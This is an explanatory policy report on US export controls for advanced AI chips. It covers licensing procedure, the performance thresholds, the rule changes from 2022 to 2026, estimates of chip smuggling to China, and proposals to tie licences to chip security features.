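# Export controls on advanced AI chips and the staging of licences alongside chip security features

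## How the United States licenses exports of AI chips

United States export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has enforced these rules since October 2022, mainly to keep China from using American technology in military and intelligence systems. Chinese companies still get restricted chips through smuggling, and they can rent computing power in other countries. One proposed remedy is staged licensing, which would reuse the parts of the ordinary licensing system. BIS would grant licences on condition that the chips carry security features that let regulators check where a chip is or limit what it can do, and it would require more as those features mature.

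### Chips and their route to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of a neural network's computation. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips at issue. In Nvidia's H200, a typical example that went on sale in 2024, one large piece of silicon (the die) does the arithmetic, and stacks of fast memory beside it hold the model's numerical parameters, or weights.

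Developers need many chips to train a large AI model. An H200 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. If training takes 10^26 operations, a plausible round figure, a single H200 would need about 8,000 years, while 100,000 of them linked by fast networks would need about a month. Running a trained model also takes chips in proportion to use, because each request occupies some of them. A company with more chips can therefore serve more users or operate more AI agents at once.

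The number of chips matters more than any individual chip. In the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that now governs much of this trade, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is worried about computing power on the scale of a data centre, enough to train or run models that could help with weapons development or cyber-espionage.

Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, or contract manufacturer, which for leading AI chips is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then joins the die to its memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Server makers such as Dell, Foxconn and Supermicro install the packaged chips, often eight to a server, and sell the servers directly or through distributors. The last buyer is a data centre operator, which may use the chips itself or rent them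 out over the network. By then a chip may have crossed several borders and changed hands several times, and its designer may not know who owns it. Most diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow, becomes possible in these later steps, which involve many small resellers. Regulators keep placing duties on designers and foundries partly because there are few of them and they are easy to find.

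The designer also keeps some technical control over the chip after the sale through firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. A designer can build a chip to run only firmware that carries the designer's cryptographic signature. Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running. It lets someone confirm remotely that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. A chip security mechanism is any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that detects or prevents diversion or unauthorised use of a chip, such as a location check that runs in software or a tamper-proof seal on a server.

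### The law and its reach to Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) summarises the Act as authorising the government to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unauthorised exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or use of an item within one foreign country.

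BIS writes and amends the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They include the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of item a numbered entry. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Paragraphs ending in ".z" in nine further entries cover other products that reach the same performance, so that a seller cannot avoid the controls by classifying an AI server as, say, encryption equipment.

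The Act lets BIS change the EAR without advance notice or public comment. The November 2026 rule on remote access appeared for public inspection on a Monday and took effect that Thursday. For a staged scheme this is convenient, and also a weakness: a schedule that BIS can write in a week it can also tear up in a week, and chip designers plan their products years ahead. (Readers of the new rule will also meet the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older texts have "AI". An executive order changed the official vocabulary, and the controlled goods are the same.)

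A chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia can need American permission, mainly because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Finished AI chips from Taiwan easily meet this test, because chip designers everywhere rely on American design software and TSMC's factories rely on American tools for depositing, etching and inspecting layers of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same approach to chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the chip version, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote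 Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses foundries as a checkpoint. A foundry sees a layout of transistors and may not know what the finished product will do or who is behind the order. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) therefore requires foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in entry 3A090 unless specified facts, such as BIS's approval of the designer, show otherwise. Since November 2026, designers in countries that face a licence requirement have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

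### Measuring a chip: total processing performance and performance density

The control entries describe chips by numbers and name no products. The principal number is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The formal definition counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them. Manufacturers' data sheets already count each such step as two operations, so in practice

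TPP = published trillions of operations per second × bit length.

Multiplying by bit length makes different number formats comparable, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The calculation uses the highest result across formats and excludes rates that depend on "sparsity", a technique in which the hardware skips zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Without this measure, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones, each under the TPP limit. The thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip that meets any row below is controlled.

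| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Both entries exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, a category that includes most gaming cards.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense rate is half that, 1,979. Multiplying this by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit in 3A090.a.1. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

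The H20 is a slower version that Nvidia built for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its published dense rate is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. On a die of the same size, the performance density is about 2.9. The H20 therefore misses 3A090.b.1 by 32 points of TPP and 3A090.b.2 by about 0.3 of performance density, so Nvidia clearly designed it to stay just under the thresholds.

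TPP measures arithmetic but not memory speed, although a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth (4,000 gigabytes per second against 4,800). BIS addressed this in April 2025 by writing directly to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20, a power it holds in addition to the published thresholds. In its January 2026 rule for sales to China, BIS added a second measure, "total DRAM bandwidth", which Pillsbury, another law firm, explains as the combined speed of the links between the chip and its memory. Chips qualify for the rule's easier review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and only just qualifies.

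BIS also adds up TPP across chips to measure the computing power of a sale or a data centre. Under the November 2026 rule, for instance, a data centre may provide certain foreign companies with up to 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power without a licence. At 15,832 TPP each, that is just under 758 H200s, or about 95 eight-chip servers.

### Which sales need a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's destination and recipient. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules always name it separately. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover other countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns. Advanced AI chips need a licence for all of these destinations, except some close US partners that are also in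 a D group. In November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but companies there with an American parent can still receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the transactions.

The headquarters rule prevents Chinese companies from avoiding the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary in a country outside the groups. It requires a licence, whatever the chips' destination, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. For example, a cloud company registered in Ireland, with Irish staff and an Irish data centre, needs a licence for an H200 if its ultimate parent is in Beijing, but not if its ultimate parent is in Germany.

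BIS introduced the headquarters rule in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme of January 2025, moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the broader scheme. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Regional stability* still showed a worldwide licence requirement, although BIS was not enforcing most of it. Exporters asked whether the headquarters rule had lapsed too, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it had not. The later November rule removed the broader scheme from the text and restated the headquarters rule.

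The rule can be difficult to apply because the exporter has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises sellers to examine the corporate structure of both customers and end users. A smuggler who uses a front company and a nominee owner will get past a careless check, and perhaps a careful one.

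The headquarters rule also depends on who receives the chip, who may not be the one using it. With remote access, someone in another country uses a chip over a network without the chip being moved. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity in this way fell outside the EAR. A Chinese developer could therefore rent restricted chips from a foreign owner without a licence, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows this gap by requiring a licence from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are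 exempt. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

### From application to decision

A scheme of staged licences has to distinguish the licence requirement from the licence review policy, which people who discuss chip controls often confuse. A licence requirement is the duty to obtain permission to export. The licence review policy is the standard by which BIS judges applications, which can be a presumption of denial, case-by-case review or a presumption of approval. When newspapers reported in January 2026 that the United States had opened the Chinese market to the H200, BIS had kept the licence requirement and changed only the review policy, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

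A licence exception removes the need to apply for a licence if the export meets stated conditions. The Advanced Computing Authorized exception, as set out in the Federal Register in April 2024, let sellers ship specified chips to countries in groups D:1 and D:4 without applying for a licence or notifying BIS. A licence condition applies after BIS has granted a licence, and the exporter or buyer must meet it for the licence to remain valid. A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so sellers may ship it listed goods without a licence for each sale.

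Take an American exporter that wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. It first classifies the chip, which at a TPP of 15,832 falls under 3A090.a. China is in Country Group D:5, so the sale needs a licence, and no exception helps. The exporter would then like case-by-case review, for which the January 2026 rule demands a set of certifications:

- Exports under the licence will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert foundry capacity from them.
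- Total shipments of the model to China and Macau will stay at or below half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will confirm the chips' specifications before they leave, though it may test a sample from each batch.

The exporter must also list any remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Without the certifications, the application faces a presumption of denial. A shipment sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai faces the same presumption, because the more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. To qualify, the chips must first be brought to the United States and pass the test before they are exported.

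The exporter files the application through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. Instructions in force in August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also required the order's aggregate TPP, here 15,832,000. Part 750 of the EAR and a 1995 executive order govern the review. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, unless it returns the application or decides it alone. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President.

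The process has a nominal limit of 90 days. That limit excludes time the government spends waiting for more information from the applicant, checking the buyer or seeking assurances from a foreign government, so a difficult case can take far longer. BIS expected the January rule alone to bring in about 100 more applications a year. Though small if reviews involve only paperwork, that increase would be large if each application raised technical questions about a security feature.

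BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it without action, or announce that it intends to deny it, in which case the exporter has 20 days to reply. An approved licence normally lasts four years. The exporter must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to the buyer, and must keep records for five years. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the licence at any time without notice. Revocation stops further shipments but does not bring back the 1,000 chips already in Shanghai. Under an ordinary licence, BIS relies almost entirely on paperwork and occasional inspections to learn what happens to those chips.

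## What the controls are for and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

Officials have given three main reasons for restricting AI chips: to keep advanced computing out of Chinese military and intelligence programmes, to preserve the American lead in AI, and to keep the rest of the world buying American chips. These aims often support different decisions about the same sale. BIS has rewritten its rules several times since 2022, partly because buyers and sellers adapted to each version and partly because successive officials ranked the aims differently.

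### The aims and where they conflict

The military aim of the controls is the least disputed. In a statement on corrections to its 2023 rules, BIS said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The rules also cover civilian buyers, because officials do not trust promises of civilian use. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", companies share technology with the armed forces, and a front company can buy chips on another organisation's behalf. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists China's top nuclear weapons laboratory among the blacklisted organisations that got around the restrictions.

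Preserving a lead is a much broader aim. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists cutting off China's access to the future of AI first among the strategic reasons for the 2022 and 2023 rules. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, still makes this case. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the newest rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race".

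Selling more chips serves the commercial aim. When it announced that same rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business. Much of the reasoning is that most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. A country that builds its first data centres with Nvidia chips will therefore probably buy more of them, and the revenue pays for research on the next generation.

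Suppose a Chinese online retailer applies to buy H200s. An official who cares mainly about weapons might approve the sale after checking the buyer. One who wants the largest possible lead would refuse, because using the new chips to run the shop would free the retailer's older ones for training models. One who wants to protect American market share would approve quickly, before the retailer turns to Huawei. The November 2026 rule follows the first view here, exempting commercial recommender systems because they pose less of a security threat, although the exemption is hard to reconcile with a policy of maximum lead.

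The aims also conflict outside China. A licence requirement for Malaysia makes diversion harder, but it also gives a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese customers a reason to look at Chinese suppliers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, called the 2023 revision a difficult balancing act (CNAS, 2023). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that credibility is also at stake. That concern is reasonable, because sellers and allies who expect a reversal have little reason to invest in compliance.

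Chip controls have also become leverage in trade talks with Beijing, although none of the rules state this as an aim. In September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping as the two leaders met, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A staged licensing scheme would need some protection from such talks, because a chip designer will not spend years on a security feature if a summit could soon remove the need for it.

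### October 2022 and the chips that fell just under its limits

BIS began the controls in late August 2022 with letters telling Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best data-centre chips to China. The companies disclosed this around 1 September, and weeks of confusion followed until BIS announced the full policy on 7 October. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the new controls a landmark in US–China relations.

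The October rule restricted exports of finished chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Blocking only finished chips would have shielded Chinese suppliers from foreign competition, so BIS tried to hold those suppliers back at the same time.

The rule set two limits for chips and controlled those that reached both. The limits were a score of 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for moving data between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and BIS expected slow links to make large clusters inefficient. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-centre chip, met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

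Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the computing performance the same and sold the chip in China as the A800. In 2023 it did the same with the newer H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. BIS later judged that such chips gave buyers "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025).

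CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in the original design of the controls. BIS underestimated how much developers could achieve by linking large numbers of weaker chips, even though this is inefficient. It also relied too heavily on the speed of links between chips, which a manufacturer can understate or make adjustable after the sale.

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, later showed that the slower links mattered little. According to its December 2024 technical report, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. Its engineers had the chips send data while they were still calculating, and limited how many servers each piece of data had to reach. Working around the restriction took engineering effort and a share of each chip's capacity, but V3 still competed with leading American models of the time.

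### The October 2023 revision and its limits

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and introduced the thresholds for TPP and performance density that still apply. It extended the licence requirement to countries that are not under the arms embargo but through which chips might reach China, and it added the headquarters rule for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. The rule was to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied to its chips immediately, which ended the chance for last-minute shipments. A staged scheme with deadlines announced years ahead will have the same problem on a larger scale, because buyers will have a reason to stock up before each deadline.

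Nvidia responded with the H20. Its slow arithmetic makes it a poor choice for training, but its fast memory suits it to running trained models. Though its hardware had not changed, the H20 became more valuable when developers began to build models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Chinese manufacturing also did better than BIS had assumed when it designed the controls. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese foundry SMIC. (The figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips.) CSIS points out in its review of the Biden-era controls that the processor was well beyond the 14/16-nanometre level at which BIS had hoped to hold Chinese factories.

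BIS therefore turned back to manufacturing. Its December 2024 rules added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List of restricted parties and rewarded countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for adopting matching controls. They also restricted the fast stacked memory in AI chips, known as high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms could not yet make well. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes further rules that followed within weeks, including requirements for foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule.

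### The H20 ban and its reversal

After BIS required a licence for the H20 in a letter of 9 April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July the government assured the company that it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the decision on commercial grounds, saying that the United States should sell China enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

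In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawyers objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Under the January 2026 policy on H200s, the government instead charges a 25% tariff, which *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains is due when the chips enter the United States for their required test.

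Beijing then reduced demand for the H20. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any, but officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20. Sales of the chip were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April.

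China can block sales that the US has approved, so a scheme that ties licences to security features cannot assume that buyers will accept whatever conditions BIS attaches. Beijing objected to location tracking before any law required it, so the features may give China a reason to refuse the chips.

### The lapse of the AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2026 guidance

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 after protests from industry and allied governments. It promised a replacement but had none ready, and it left exporters unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied.

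That doubt lasted a year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its guidance on 31 May 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had added to the confusion, although the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything. Nobody has established how many chips reached Chinese-owned buyers during that year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

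The guidance was lenient about past conduct, allowing genuine data centre operators that were otherwise obeying the rules to continue using and servicing their chips "until further notice". It also pointed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, reads as a possible sign of closer enforcement. BIS had suspended a rule by press announcement without listing which parts survived, and it took a year to clarify this. A scheme with several stages will create many more opportunities for that kind of mistake, so each amendment ought to state which earlier duties remain in force.

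### The rule of 16 November 2026

By 2026 Chinese developers could rent advanced chips remotely, which was simpler than buying them through foreign subsidiaries. The Institute for Security and Technology describes remote access as a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. The government's response is the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50).

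The rule came the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). BIS's press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A scheme that depends on technical judgements about chip features will suffer if the agency with the licensing staff does not write the rules.

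The central control, the limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP on unlicensed service to companies from embargoed countries and Macau, applies to data centres "wherever located". BIS will review licence applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) draws out three details that make the control harder to avoid:

- Operators must add together data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole, so splitting a cluster between connected buildings does not help.
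- The duty continues after the sale. If an operator buys chips for German customers and later switches them to Chinese ones above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change.
- Exporters cannot use the *de minimis* rule, which normally releases foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

A cluster below the threshold can still do useful work. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. On a cluster at the threshold, the same training run would take about five months instead of two, but a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at ordinary efficiency. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models in one place. It does much less to stop a company from running finished models, because the company can spread its users over many separate data centres and stay below the threshold in each.

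The rule's other main control is the licence requirement for Indonesia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. Data centres anywhere that were already providing large amounts of computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Qualifying shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Press accounts give different dates and scope.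 Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately on the Monday of its release, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, gives the 90 days to companies with pending chip sales and places the affected data centres in embargoed countries.

The legality of earlier deployments that served Chinese customers remotely will probably remain in dispute after these deadlines pass. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "contestable assertions" on this point. Operators had relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that renting out computing power was not an export. If BIS now treats some of that business as a past violation, operators may be slower to trust its assurances about any new scheme.

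### The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts

Congress may soon take some of these choices away from BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the one after the H200's) to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies that supply chipmaking equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt American limits on sales to China, and would apply American controls to their products if they refused.

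Senator Jim Banks had the AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's annual defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach all three (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

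BIS already presumes denial for the main Blackwell data-centre chips, whose TPP is well above the 21,000 limit in the January 2026 rule. In practice, AI OVERWATCH would prevent the administration from relaxing that policy. While the ban lasted, BIS also could not reward better security features with access to better chips, an incentive that a staged scheme might offer.

### Evidence on whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

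Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of the most useful evidence comes from Chinese companies' statements. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent told investors in late 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips. A listed company has little to gain from telling investors that it cannot expand, even if executives like to blame Washington for their difficulties.

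In the first weeks of the November 2026 rule, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data centre plans abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Lenders slowed or paused finance for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, counts four loans worth $7.8 billion that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but no reported cancellations. These reactions also suggest that Chinese companies cannot get equally good chips at home, since they would otherwise have little reason to rent so much capacity abroad.

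Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft spent about $35 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Chip controls explain only part of the gap, because American cloud companies also have larger revenues and easier access to capital, and construction costs more in the United States.

The case that the controls failed rests mostly on the quality of Chinese models. The policy report on The Republic of Agora's site concluded in March 2025 that China's AI ecosystem remained competitive despite the resources successive administrations had put into restricting it. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models since then, so the 2022 rule did not keep China from being among the leading AI developers, as some had expected it to.

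But those models are a weak test of what strict controls could do. Chinese developers bought A800s and H800s legally until October 2023 and could use them for years afterwards. They bought H20s until April 2025, rented better chips abroad until November 2026, and obtained others through smugglers. They also learned from published research and found more efficient ways to train. And a good model shows only that a company had enough chips for one training run. A shortage would probably appear first when the company tried to serve hundreds of millions of users or run large numbers of AI agents.

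On balance, the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies and have delayed them, though nobody has measured well by how much. Chinese developers have still built models close to the best. How much more a tighter system would achieve depends on how many chips still get past the controls.

### The argument that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say the controls strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. Before 2022 most Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software. The controls forced them to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gave those suppliers revenue, customers with high standards, and programmers who had to make the software work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that the policy had failed, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to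 50%. Nvidia had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible that the controls helped Chinese suppliers in this way. In September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted independence long before 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its industrial policy in 2015. Analysts found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in a cryptocurrency machine in July 2022, three months before the first rule, so the processor in Huawei's phone continued a programme already under way. The H20 episode also supports this reply, because Chinese officials steered companies away from the chip when Washington offered to resume sales. Critics can answer that Beijing had by then learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American supply,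 and the episode alone cannot settle who is right.

The effect of cutting chip imports depends largely on what limits Chinese production. If Chinese factories already make as many AI chips as they can, cutting imports by 100,000 chips leaves China with 100,000 fewer. If they have spare capacity and lack only customers, domestic chips replace many of the lost imports. Evidence from 2025 favours the first case. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and manufacturers needed foreign equipment and high-bandwidth memory to make many more. His figure is an American official's estimate and is now out of date. Alibaba's claim for the V900 does not update this estimate, because the claim concerns the performance of one chip, not how many a foundry can produce.

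The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese chipmakers can use their profits and guaranteed demand to finance new factories. The controls on chipmaking equipment are supposed to prevent that, so the two sets of controls depend on each other. Restrictions on chips gain more time if Chinese factories stay short of tools than if they catch up. A timetable for staged licences should therefore take account of Chinese output. Buyers in China and elsewhere will accept security conditions more readily while American chips are clearly better than those they could get without such conditions.

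## The case for tying licences to chip security

The argument for putting security conditions in chip licences consists of five claims:

1. Smugglers are moving restricted chips to China in large numbers.
2. BIS cannot see where chips go after export.
3. Security features would reveal diversion or deter it.
4. With better information, BIS could approve sales that it now refuses or delays.
5. The gains outweigh the costs.

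The evidence of large-scale smuggling is strong, although estimates of its size are rough. There is much less evidence that BIS would approve more sales if chips had security features. Chip companies care most about whether it would, because a condition that brings no extra approvals only adds a burden.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has counted the chips that reach China illegally, so researchers estimate the number from indictments and press investigations. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the 8-bit computing power of an Nvidia H100, which has the same TPP as the H200. A newer B200 counts as about two and a half. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

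Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the scale of chip smuggling to China twice, once from each end of the smuggling route. At the export end, it listed a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The guess about how much smuggling goes undetected accounts for most of the range in Epoch's estimate, as a hand calculation shows. Taking the midpoint of Epoch's range for the two largest cases, and the full amount for the rest, brings the total down to about 190,000. If 80% of that is accurate, about 153,000 remain. Epoch's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gives about 610,000. (Its full simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives 530,000.) A detection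 rate of 80% would instead give 190,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million. Epoch's guess is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

Epoch also made an estimate from the Chinese end, multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates are close, but they are not independent because they draw on some of the same cases and press reports.

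An earlier study, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), modelled two smuggling routes into China: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers in third countries, and working cloud companies, set up as fronts, that buy in bulk from server makers and send part of each order to China. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

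| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
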